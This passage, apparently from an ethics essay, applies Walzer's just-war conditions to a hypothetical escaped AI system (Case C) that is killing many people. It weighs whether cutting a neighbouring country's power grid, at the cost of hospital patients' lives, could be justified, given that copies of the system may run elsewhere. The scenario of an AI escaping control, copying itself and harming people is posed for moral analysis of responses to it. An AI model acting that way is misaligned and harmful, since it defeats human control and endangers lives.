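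An escaped system that was already killing large numbers of people (Case C) would satisfy both of Walzer's conditions. A government might then consider shutting down the power grid of a neighboring country whose computers the system was using, knowing that hospital patients there would die. It could call their deaths a side effect, but so many might die that this would do little to justify the shutdown. Walzer would still ask whether any other method had a reasonable chance of stopping the system, and whether the blackout would have one if copies were running elsewhere.
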